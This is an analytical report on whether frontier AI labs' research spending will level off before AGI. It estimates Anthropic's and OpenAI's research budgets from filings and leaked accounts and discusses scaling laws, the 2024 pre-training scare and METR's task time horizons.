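# Whether AI research spending will level off before artificial general intelligence is reached

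## What the question asks

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do practically all the cognitive work that people can do. They spend tens of billions of dollars a year on the research, and that spending has been growing rapidly. Whether the growth stops before AGI arrives matters for most predictions about AI, because many forecasters extend past trends in spending and computing power. If spending levels off first, those forecasts will have predicted AGI too early.

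A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains the most capable AI models. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted five at the frontier of computing capacity in late 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI. To train a model, specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images and worked problems, adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve the model's answers. Before a large training run, researchers run many smaller experiments to decide which methods to use in it. They also use existing models to generate practice material for new ones.

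Research spending covers computing for experiments and training, researchers' pay, and data. The biggest item is computing capacity, or compute, which labs mostly rent. Outsiders cannot always tell how much goes to each item. Epoch AI, for example, divided the spending of three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but could not separate out staff costs at Anthropic.

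### Three budgets that news reports mix

Running a finished model for customers, which engineers call inference, takes computing time, so the cost grows with use. This spending is separate from research spending.

The third budget pays for data centers and the chips inside them. This is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets. Most of it comes from the giant data center operators known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), which use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest.

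The confusion arises because the same chip can appear in every one of these accounts. Suppose Google fills a building with chips and records the cost as capital expenditure. Anthropic signs a seven-year contract to rent them and discloses the commitment. Once the chips are running, Anthropic records the rent each month as an expense, which counts as research if the chips trained a model and as a cost of serving if they answered customers. Adding together the capital expenditure, the commitment and the rent would count the same chips three times.

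Measures of spending differ enormously in size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, to estimate that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Serving customers took $2.4 billion. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), nearly all of it for computing that the company will pay for over many years. The company's headline loss is also a poor guide to its spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in that half-year to an accounting charge, which arose because the company's own valuation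 had gone up.

Capital expenditure is also a misleading measure of AI research spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' total for the year at nearly $700 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. The cost of a training run also depends on how much of the hardware's price is counted. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the cluster of chips for one of the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while developing the model would cost billions, counting only the part of the hardware's life that the work uses up.

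Research and serving are also hard to separate cleanly. Anthropic runs its machines as one shared pool and does not publish how it divides them, so any figure for its research compute is an estimate.

### What counts as levelling off

In this report, spending has levelled off if the leading labs' combined research spending, adjusted for inflation, grows by less than 20% a year for two consecutive years. We combine the labs' spending because when one lab cuts back, its customers and researchers may just move to a rival. We require two years so that one bad year or a delayed shipment of chips doesn't decide the answer.

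Growth of 20% a year would be fast in most industries, but it is close to level compared with how fast AI spending has been growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts recent growth in compute spending, for research and serving combined, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending that triples annually is nine times as large after two years, while spending that grows 20% a year is 1.44 times as large. The slower rate would leave a company with far less to spend on the next generation of machines.

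Slower growth in research spending, a falling research share (research spending divided by revenue), and a fall in the dollars spent are all reported as if they were a leveling off. The invented figures below, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars for all the leading labs combined, show how much these events can differ.

| Year | Revenue | Research spending | Growth in research spending | Research share |
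|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 200% | 75% |
| 3 | 90 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 120 | 50 | 11% | 42% |
| 5 | 140 | 55 | 10% | 39% |
| 6 | 150 | 50 | −9% | 33% |

Growth slows sharply in year 3, though the labs still spend 50% more that year than the year before. The research share falls every year, during both the boom and the plateau, so it cannot show on its own when spending levels off. Spending finishes levelling off at the end of year 5 and does not fall in dollar terms until year 6.

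Research spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of revenue. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose fourteenfold. Those costs therefore fell to roughly a third of their earlier share of revenue.

The definition also counts dollars rather than computing power, which can grow even when spending doesn't because chips and software keep getting more efficient. Axios notes that usage has so far grown faster than costs have dropped, so total spending has still climbed. If spending did flatten, cheaper computing would let the labs keep running larger experiments for some time, so progress would slow but not stop.

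### What counts as AGI

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term AGI to Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 to contrast a general system with a narrow one, such as a program that can only play chess. The term still has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". After the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, though the company did not formally claim to have reached it. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence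 with Astra model release*.

Some researchers have tried to define AGI in a way that can be measured. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as its standard, adapts psychologists' tests across ten areas of cognition, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, a later model, 57%. These scores average very uneven abilities, since both models did well on knowledge and very poorly on long-term memory. A system could therefore score 90% and still be unable to do a job that requires remembering what happened the week before.

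DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI because it includes all of the brain's capabilities, according to Mint's profile of him, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

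Hassabis has also proposed a test that requires a kind of discovery almost no human has made. Accounts differ on the dates it uses. In Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), it must reach Einstein's 1905 findings from the knowledge of 1901.

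The working definition of AGI is a system that can do practically all the cognitive work that people can do. This is more demanding than minimal AGI because it includes the work of diagnosticians, tax lawyers and structural engineers, which most people cannot do, but it does not require the ability of an Einstein.

The answer can depend on which definition of AGI is used, even when the facts are the same. Suppose minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and research spending levels off in 2030. If minimal AGI counts, the answer is no, because spending did not level off first. If only full AGI counts, the answer is yes, because Legg's interval would put it between 2031 and 2034. On Brockman's reading, the question was settled in September 2026. Two people who disagree about whether spending will level off before AGI may still expect spending to follow the same path.

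### The two positions

Recent investment trends support those who expect spending to level off. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found that the capital received by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) was growing by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.5 a year. If these trends continued to July 2027, the three totals would come to about $780 billion, over 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States. By 2033, they would exceed the wealth of the world. The trend therefore has to break, and Heninger and Kidd concluded that only revenue well above the companies' own projections could keep it going much longer.

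A second argument for the same position concerns the rising cost of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If steady progress requires inputs to keep multiplying, the next step will eventually cost more than anyone can earn from it, even if it improves AI as much as the last one did.

The opposing position is that each gain in capability brings in revenue that pays for the next, until AGI arrives. *AI in 2030* makes a large part of this case. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, though its authors state that the views are their own. It argues that AI will be worth trillions of dollars if it can raise productivity across the economy, and that lab revenue tripling each year would pass hundreds of billions before 2030, enough to justify the spending. AI might also do part of the research it pays for. In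 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", having AI improve AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

The two camps disagree about how fast research costs grow relative to revenue. If each new step in capability multiplies the cost of research by *c* and revenue by *g*, the share of revenue spent on research changes by a factor of *c*/*g* with every step. When *g* is larger, research becomes easier to afford as it grows. When *c* is 3 and *g* is 2, a lab that starts by spending half its revenue on research spends 75% after one step and 112% after two, and from then on it needs outside funding.

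Recent evidence favours the second camp, at least for one company. Anthropic's fourteenfold and fivefold increases put *g* far above *c*. Heninger and Kidd recorded a "base case" projection of $12 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2027, and it took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. They also assumed that labs spend most of the capital they receive, whereas Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's account, had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still held $131 billion of it. But this was one lab growing from a small base, and a ratio like that cannot hold for long in a finite economy.

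The optimistic case is also incomplete, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Even if spending can keep growing to 2030, AGI may not arrive by then, because nobody knows how much more computing it would take or whether it also needs new ideas. Progress can be faster or slower than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI gave proving a substantive new theorem as an example of a task where scaling had brought little improvement, but within about a year AI systems were settling old open problems in mathematics.

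### Four routes to levelling off, and the ways past them

Spending could level off because of weak returns, lack of funds, physical limits, or a decision to slow.

If returns are weak, the labs could raise more money but choose not to, because another dollar of research would add too little capability or revenue. Labs could also lack funds for research that would pay off, because investors and lenders will not cover the years before it does. Worry about a lack of funds grew in 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a global sell-off in technology shares as investors came to doubt that borrowing to fund data centers would pay off quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as its test case that August, judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Weak returns and a lack of funds are hard to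 tell apart from outside, since disappointing models also make investors less willing to fund research.

Physical limits mean too few chips or too little electricity. A shortage raises prices, so spending can keep rising for a while after the amount of computing stops growing. Under a definition based on dollars, that would not yet count as leveling off.

A decision to slow could come from governments or from the labs. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the company must be willing to hold off on further scaling when it isn't confident enough in safety. In a blog post quoted by R&D World, Anthropic favoured having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do so alone. A pause of a few weeks, such as the one OpenAI imposed on Astra's training, would barely show in annual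 spending figures.

Spending may also not level off before AGI is reached. Revenue may stay ahead of costs until then. AGI may arrive before any limit stops spending from growing, perhaps because AI takes over much of the research. Labs may keep increasing their spending despite poor returns because each fears that a rival will reach AGI alone, and labs inside Alphabet or Meta can draw on their parent company's profits. Or growth may settle at 30% or 40% a year, which would be a severe slowdown but not enough to meet the definition of leveling off.

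Judging between these outcomes takes eight steps. The first is to measure what the labs spend on research alone, and the second is to estimate what more research spending achieves. The third is to use those two results to work out how much a lab would choose to spend, and the fourth is to identify who will cover the part that revenue does not. The fifth is to practise telling a real slowdown from a false one, using the market scare of autumn 2026. The sixth is to examine the limits that money cannot easily lift (chips, power, law and the labs' own restraint), and the seventh is to study earlier technologies that drew in capital on a similar scale. The last step, which is reasonable only after the others, is to estimate the odds that spending levels off before artificial general intelligence is reached.

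## Measuring what the labs spend on research

Anthropic is the only standalone frontier lab that has published its accounts, so the measurement starts there. The company filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added results for July to September a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The accounts include a line for research and development, but it does not quite match research spending as defined above. Compute, the company's largest cost, is spread across several lines.

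### Anthropic's research and development line

Cost of revenue is mostly the compute that serves paying customers. Sales and marketing includes the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies for reselling Claude. Research and development covers researchers' pay and most of the remaining compute, including the compute Anthropic's staff use to run Claude.

Most coverage of the filing left out Anthropic's total research and development spending, but it can be estimated from the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers). OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, calculated in *Anthropic's S-1* that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would lower the gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%. On revenue of $16.29 billion, that margin implies costs of $7.25 billion. The actual cost of revenue was $2.38 billion,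 so half of research and development must be about $4.9 billion, and the total about $9.7 billion.

A second calculation supports this figure. Anthropic's revenue plus its operating loss of $0.7 billion gives total operating costs of $17.0 billion. Subtracting the cost of revenue and the $3.2 billion that Hindustan Times reports for sales, marketing and partnerships leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration together. If research cost $9.7 billion, administration cost $1.7 billion, which is plausible for a company with about 5,300 employees.

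Anthropic therefore spent about 60% of its revenue on research. Tom's Hardware calculated that this spending had grown fivefold in a year, which implies that Anthropic spent about $2 billion the year before, well over its revenue of $1.2 billion.

Compute made up most of the $9.7 billion. Tom's Hardware reached its minimum of $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use by subtracting from the compute bill the cost of revenue and $0.64 billion, the most that free users could have cost. Research alone could be smaller, because some internal use isn't research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express, and much of that work is research, but a salesperson who asks Claude to draft an email uses the same pool of chips.

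The other $3.8 billion went to pay, data and smaller items. Some of the pay was in shares rather than cash. OnlyCFO puts stock-based pay at $2.2 billion for the half-year across the whole company. If all of it went to researchers, research spending without it would be $7.5 billion, so the cash figure lies between $7.5 billion and $9.7 billion.

Research spending can reasonably be measured with or without pay in shares. Shares are a real cost to the company's owners, and researchers would presumably want more cash if they received none. But a lab does not need to raise money for the shares it grants, so the number without them is better for judging whether it could run out of funds. The value of a share grant also depends on the company's valuation at the time. A lab whose valuation has tripled can report much higher research costs without hiring anyone, and a fall in its valuation could make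 research appear to level off.

### What the third quarter adds

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, $14.4 billion (329%) more than in the same period a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than half of the total. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, which on revenue of $11.6 billion implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion.

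Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), this happened because the company bought compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the short-term compute at $5 billion. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

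Operating losses are therefore a poor measure of research spending. They also depend on revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research costs rose about fivefold while its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $0.7 billion. One-off costs distort losses too. Anthropic's 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion included a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

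Anthropic has not published how much of its third-quarter compute went to research, and the share may have changed since the first half because the company can move the same chips between research and customers. If research and internal use kept the two-thirds share they had in the first half, they took about $6.5 billion. If all of the increase since the second quarter went to customers, they stayed near $3.7 billion. The lower figure is plausible because Anthropic tends to buy short-term compute when customer demand exceeds its supply. Even that figure comes to $15 billion a year.

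The range is wide because research and customers draw on the same pool of compute, so changes in research spending may not show up in the total. Anthropic could shift a third of its research compute to customers in a busy quarter, and its total bill would not change. When customer demand falls, idle chips can go back to experiments, so research spending might rise as the business weakens. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company's expectation that its use of short-term compute will keep increasing in the near term, so the total will probably remain a noisy measure of research spending for several more quarters.

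### Why commitments are not spending

Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments are promises to buy or lease, and the company has not yet paid most of the money. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. About $447.5 billion, including that $69.8 billion, falls due before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, of which about $2.9 billion must have fallen in the last quarter. Its compute bill for the 12 months to September 2026 was therefore about $21.7 billion. Contracts already signed would more than triple the bill in the following 12 months, if the suppliers deliver on time and Anthropic uses what it has ordered. The recorded expense could rise more slowly, because some of the money may go on hardware that is depreciated over several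 years.

Anthropic's commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then drop to about $30 billion a year. Companies sign most contracts only a few years before they need the capacity, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic plans to cut back in 2031. The totals for later years will rise as those years get closer.

Some of the labs' spending commitments are firmer than others. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total whether or not it uses the machines. But Anthropic's deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic could drop it if it wanted to slow down.

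Reports of the total published within a few weeks of each other have ranged from about $450 billion to $895 billion, mostly because they count different things. The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion covers cloud computing agreements. Tom's Hardware reached roughly $800 billion by adding equipment leases and an estimate for chips that Google and others will deliver from 2028 to 2031. The $895.4 billion in the amended filing also includes short-term commitments and deals that Anthropic signed after September.

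Anthropic is also changing how it gets its compute, which will make its accounts harder to interpret. So far it has mostly rented, and OnlyCFO puts its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 at only $482 million. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes a new program, Anthropic Direct, in which the company buys chips itself and installs them in rented data centers. A company that buys chips pays for them upfront but records the expense over their working life. A lab that bought $10 billion of chips and used them for five years would record $2 billion a year. If it had previously rented the same capacity, its recorded research costs could fall even as its cash spending rose.

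### OpenAI's costs and plans

OpenAI has not published its accounts. Outsiders know its 2025 figures from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research accounted for about $19 billion of the costs, so OpenAI spent nearly $1.50 on research for every dollar of revenue.

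Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That share does not isolate research spending, because OpenAI also used Microsoft's machines to serve customers, and 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

Anthropic's filing makes it possible to check estimates published before official accounts were available. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of the company's projections: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, a total of $9.7 billion. The combined estimate for research compute and inference, $6.8 billion, was close to the actual $7.3 billion. However, total operating costs came to about $12.6 billion, and the legal settlement explains only half the gap between that figure and Epoch AI's total. OpenAI's 2025 figures are better evidence than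 projections because auditors had checked them, but its figures for 2026 and later are projections.

OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 has risen from about $25 billion to about $45 billion, according to press reports. Cash burn, the money that leaves a company minus the money that comes in, is not research spending either, but it allows a rough estimate. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives expected revenue of about $36 billion for the year. Adding the burn to the revenue suggests that OpenAI will pay out between $61 billion and $81 billion. If research takes the same share of that as it took of costs in 2025, it will come to between $34 billion and $45 billion. The estimate is crude because the outflow includes purchases of equipment and leaves out stock-based pay.

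Estimates of OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030 have been $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. Stan traces the $600 billion figure to February 2026, when OpenAI told investors its target was around that amount, and the $856 billion figure to a presentation the company prepared in July for a computing deal. The July figure may cover more, because OpenAI described it as computing power and infrastructure, whereas it described the February figure as compute. The plan therefore probably grew by at most 43% in those five months. The $750 billion figure adds little without a clear date and scope.

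All three figures include the cost of serving customers, so none is a research budget. They do show how fast OpenAI expects its compute spending to grow. Judging roughly by its payments to Microsoft, OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. Spending $600 billion from 2026 to 2030 would then require growth of about 75% a year, and $856 billion would require about 90%. If the 2025 figure was $25 billion instead, these rates fall to about 60% and 75%. OpenAI is planning for slower growth than it has had, but its research spending would still grow much faster than the 20% a year that would count as levelling off, unless research gets a much smaller share of the compute.

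Stan also shows why cash burn can mislead: it can fall while research spending rises. Between May and July, OpenAI cut its projected burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion while its compute plans were growing. Partners pay for much of the construction, and their money does not appear in OpenAI's burn.

### How fast compute spending is growing

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion on an annualized basis in the third quarter of 2026. That is a roughly ninetyfold increase in a little over three years, or slightly more than fourfold a year, compared with about threefold a year at OpenAI.

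Those rates cover research and serving together, but at Anthropic research spending has grown faster. Tom's Hardware estimates that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving paying customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, about 2.3 times, while spending on training, research and internal use rose from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion, nearly five times. Anthropic's total compute spending therefore grew more slowly than its research spending.

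This may have reversed in the third quarter if most of the new short-term compute went to customers. Anthropic also paid more per unit of computing that quarter, so some of the fourfold growth in spending reflects scarcity rather than larger experiments.

### Experiments cost more than the final training run

Many public estimates of AI costs cover only the training run that produces a released model. Most research compute goes instead to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released.

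*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, the paper uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
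|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run from the number of calculations it needed. They divided that number by the calculations one chip performs in an hour, which is its advertised top speed multiplied by its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, because a lab pays for research months before it releases a model.

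The result depends heavily on two guesses, the chips' utilisation and their hourly price. A run of 10²⁵ calculations on the H800, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, costs about $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip per hour, but about $56 million at 15% and $3. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for such guesses. They were less certain about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model practises on problems and learns from its scores. They assumed utilisation of 5% to 20% for that stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make these runs more expensive.

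MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that model family lowers the share to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the family's experiments from the company's research total.

Even so, the central estimate puts final runs at less than a quarter of research compute at all three companies. If OpenAI's 2024 pattern still holds, the research compute behind a model costs about ten times the reported training cost, excluding pay and data. Training costs and total research spending can also grow at different rates. A lab could train final models of the same size for two years while tripling its experiments, and anyone who tracked only the largest training runs would conclude that spending had levelled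 off.

### The labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI all belong to companies with other businesses. Alphabet and Meta publish research and development figures for all their products combined, from phones and headsets to advertising systems, with no separate figure for AI models. Google trains and serves its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so outsiders have no supplier's bill from which to estimate the cost.

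The price of a lab's data centers doesn't show how much it spends on research, because the lab may rent some of the chips to a competitor. SpaceXAI, for example, has agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

This gap matters because levelling off is defined by the total spending of all the leading labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose spending is visible, together spend as much on research as the other three labs, whose spending is hidden. If spending by the first two grows 40% in a year and spending by the other three stays flat, the total grows 20%, right at the threshold. Conversely, Google could keep the total growing quickly after the two independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had run short of money.

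### The best current estimates

Research spending has not levelled off at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with usable figures. Together they spent roughly $23 billion to $27 billion on research in 2025. Rough estimates for 2026 total $55 billion to $72 billion, two to three times as much, if Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Main uncertainty |
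|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all research, 2025 | $4–8 billion | The low end counts research compute alone; the high end includes administration and sales |
| Anthropic, all research, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion | Inferred from OnlyCFO's margin calculation; $7.5 billion or more without stock-based pay |
| Anthropic, research compute, first half of 2026 | About $5.9 billion | Includes staff use of Claude that is not research |
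| Anthropic, research compute, third quarter of 2026 | $3.7–6.5 billion | Depends on how much new compute went to customers |
| Anthropic, all research, 2026 | $21–27 billion | Assumes a flat fourth quarter and steady costs for pay and data |
| OpenAI, all research, 2025 | About $19 billion | Leaked accounts; the treatment of stock-based pay may differ from Anthropic's |
| OpenAI, all research, 2026 | $34–45 billion | Inferred from projected cash burn and the 2025 research share |
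| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | No usable figure | Parent companies' accounts do not isolate the labs |
| Growth in compute spending | About 4 times a year at Anthropic, 3 times at OpenAI | Combines research with serving customers |
| Final training runs as a share of research compute | About 10–23% | Three companies, only one of them at the frontier, and its figure dates from 2024 |

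## Estimating what more research spending buys

OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending two to three times as much on research in 2026 as in 2025. Whether they keep raising their budgets depends on what the extra money buys. People who say AI has plateaued can mean very different things.

### Three things people call a plateau

Test scores can level off while models are still improving. If a model already answers 95% of an exam's questions correctly, even a much better successor can gain at most five points. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in January, when it enlarged its collection of test tasks and acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of them. Harder tests are expensive to build. For example, timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

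A plateau can also mean that extra research spending adds less capability or less revenue than it used to. For example, a lab might double its budget and get a model that is barely better. Capability and revenue can move separately, because a better model may earn no more if rivals cut their prices, and an unchanged model may earn more as companies learn to use it. Falling returns in either give a lab a reason to spend less, while a test that has become too easy only needs replacing.

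### Scaling laws

Most of the argument about returns concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that the model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the computing used for training grows. The relationship is a power law:

E = k × C⁻ᵇ

Here E is the error, C is the amount of compute, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, close to the OpenAI researchers' estimate, ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%.

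Cutting the error by 10% therefore takes about 8.2 times the compute, and each further 10% cut takes another 8.2 times as much. If the first training run costs $100 million and prices stay the same, the next three cuts cost $820 million, $6.8 billion and $56 billion. So steady progress requires exponentially growing spending, much as chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep improving their chips.

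The law also means that each doubling of spending brings the same gain, so each added dollar achieves less than the one before. This was true throughout the boom. It is therefore no sign of trouble if the latest billion dollars bought less than the first billion, but it would be if the latest doubling bought less than earlier doublings.

Two things make the arithmetic less daunting. Chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods, so the cost of each step rises more slowly than the compute in the formula. A small drop in prediction error can also come with a large change in what a model can do. Epoch AI argues that once performance on a task starts to improve substantially with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably. But nobody has a formula that connects prediction error to usefulness, so a lab can't use the curve to predict how valuable its next model will be.

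### The pre-training scare of 2024

Labs have faced one real test of how they respond to disappointing returns. In November 2024 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's successor because it improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had expected. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports that month, and Bloomberg's also covered Google and Anthropic. AFP's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that adding more data and computing power no longer brought the gains it once had.

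AFP's account contains no measurement that outsiders could check. The sources compared a new model with its makers' hopes, and nobody published a curve of error against compute. The disappointment could have meant that the scaling law had broken down, that a training run had gone badly, or that good training text was running short. It could also have meant that the law had held but a smaller error no longer produced noticeably better answers.

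Opinions divided at once. Scott Stevenson, head of the legal software company Spellbook, told AFP that some labs had focused too much on feeding in more language. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called it a fantasy that scaling would turn language models into AGI. Sam Altman posted "There is no wall". In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "Pre-training as we know it will end", as quoted in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*.

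The labs already had another way to spend their money. That September, OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such models use additional compute in two ways. Their developers add a long stage of reinforcement learning, the practice on problems described earlier. The models also write out far more intermediate working when they answer a question, which makes their answers more accurate.

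OpenAI's research spending kept rising, from about $5 billion on compute alone in 2024 to about $19 billion in total in 2025. Pay and data explain part of the difference, but hardly most of it. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, noted in 2025 that people had stopped talking about the size of pre-training clusters and were excited about a "second scaling law" for reasoning. Over the same year, its estimate of the annual revenue needed to pay for the industry's chips and data centers rose from $600 billion to about $840 billion.

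Performance improved too. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models and found that it had sped up on three of four measures. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a machine learning test that allows no outside tools, had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models.

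So when one kind of training plateaued, labs moved the money elsewhere instead of spending less. This is weaker evidence about what they would do at the next plateau, because part of the gain could happen only once. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, and a second brings it to $200 million. A third costs $900 million more. After two cheap increases, reinforcement learning is as expensive to scale as anything else. If it then disappoints, the labs will need another method that is ready to use.

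### How fast capability is growing

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of recent progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, and METR records how long they take. Each model tries every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

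The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes. The horizon also averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The likely range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model failed too few tasks to determine the curve precisely. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

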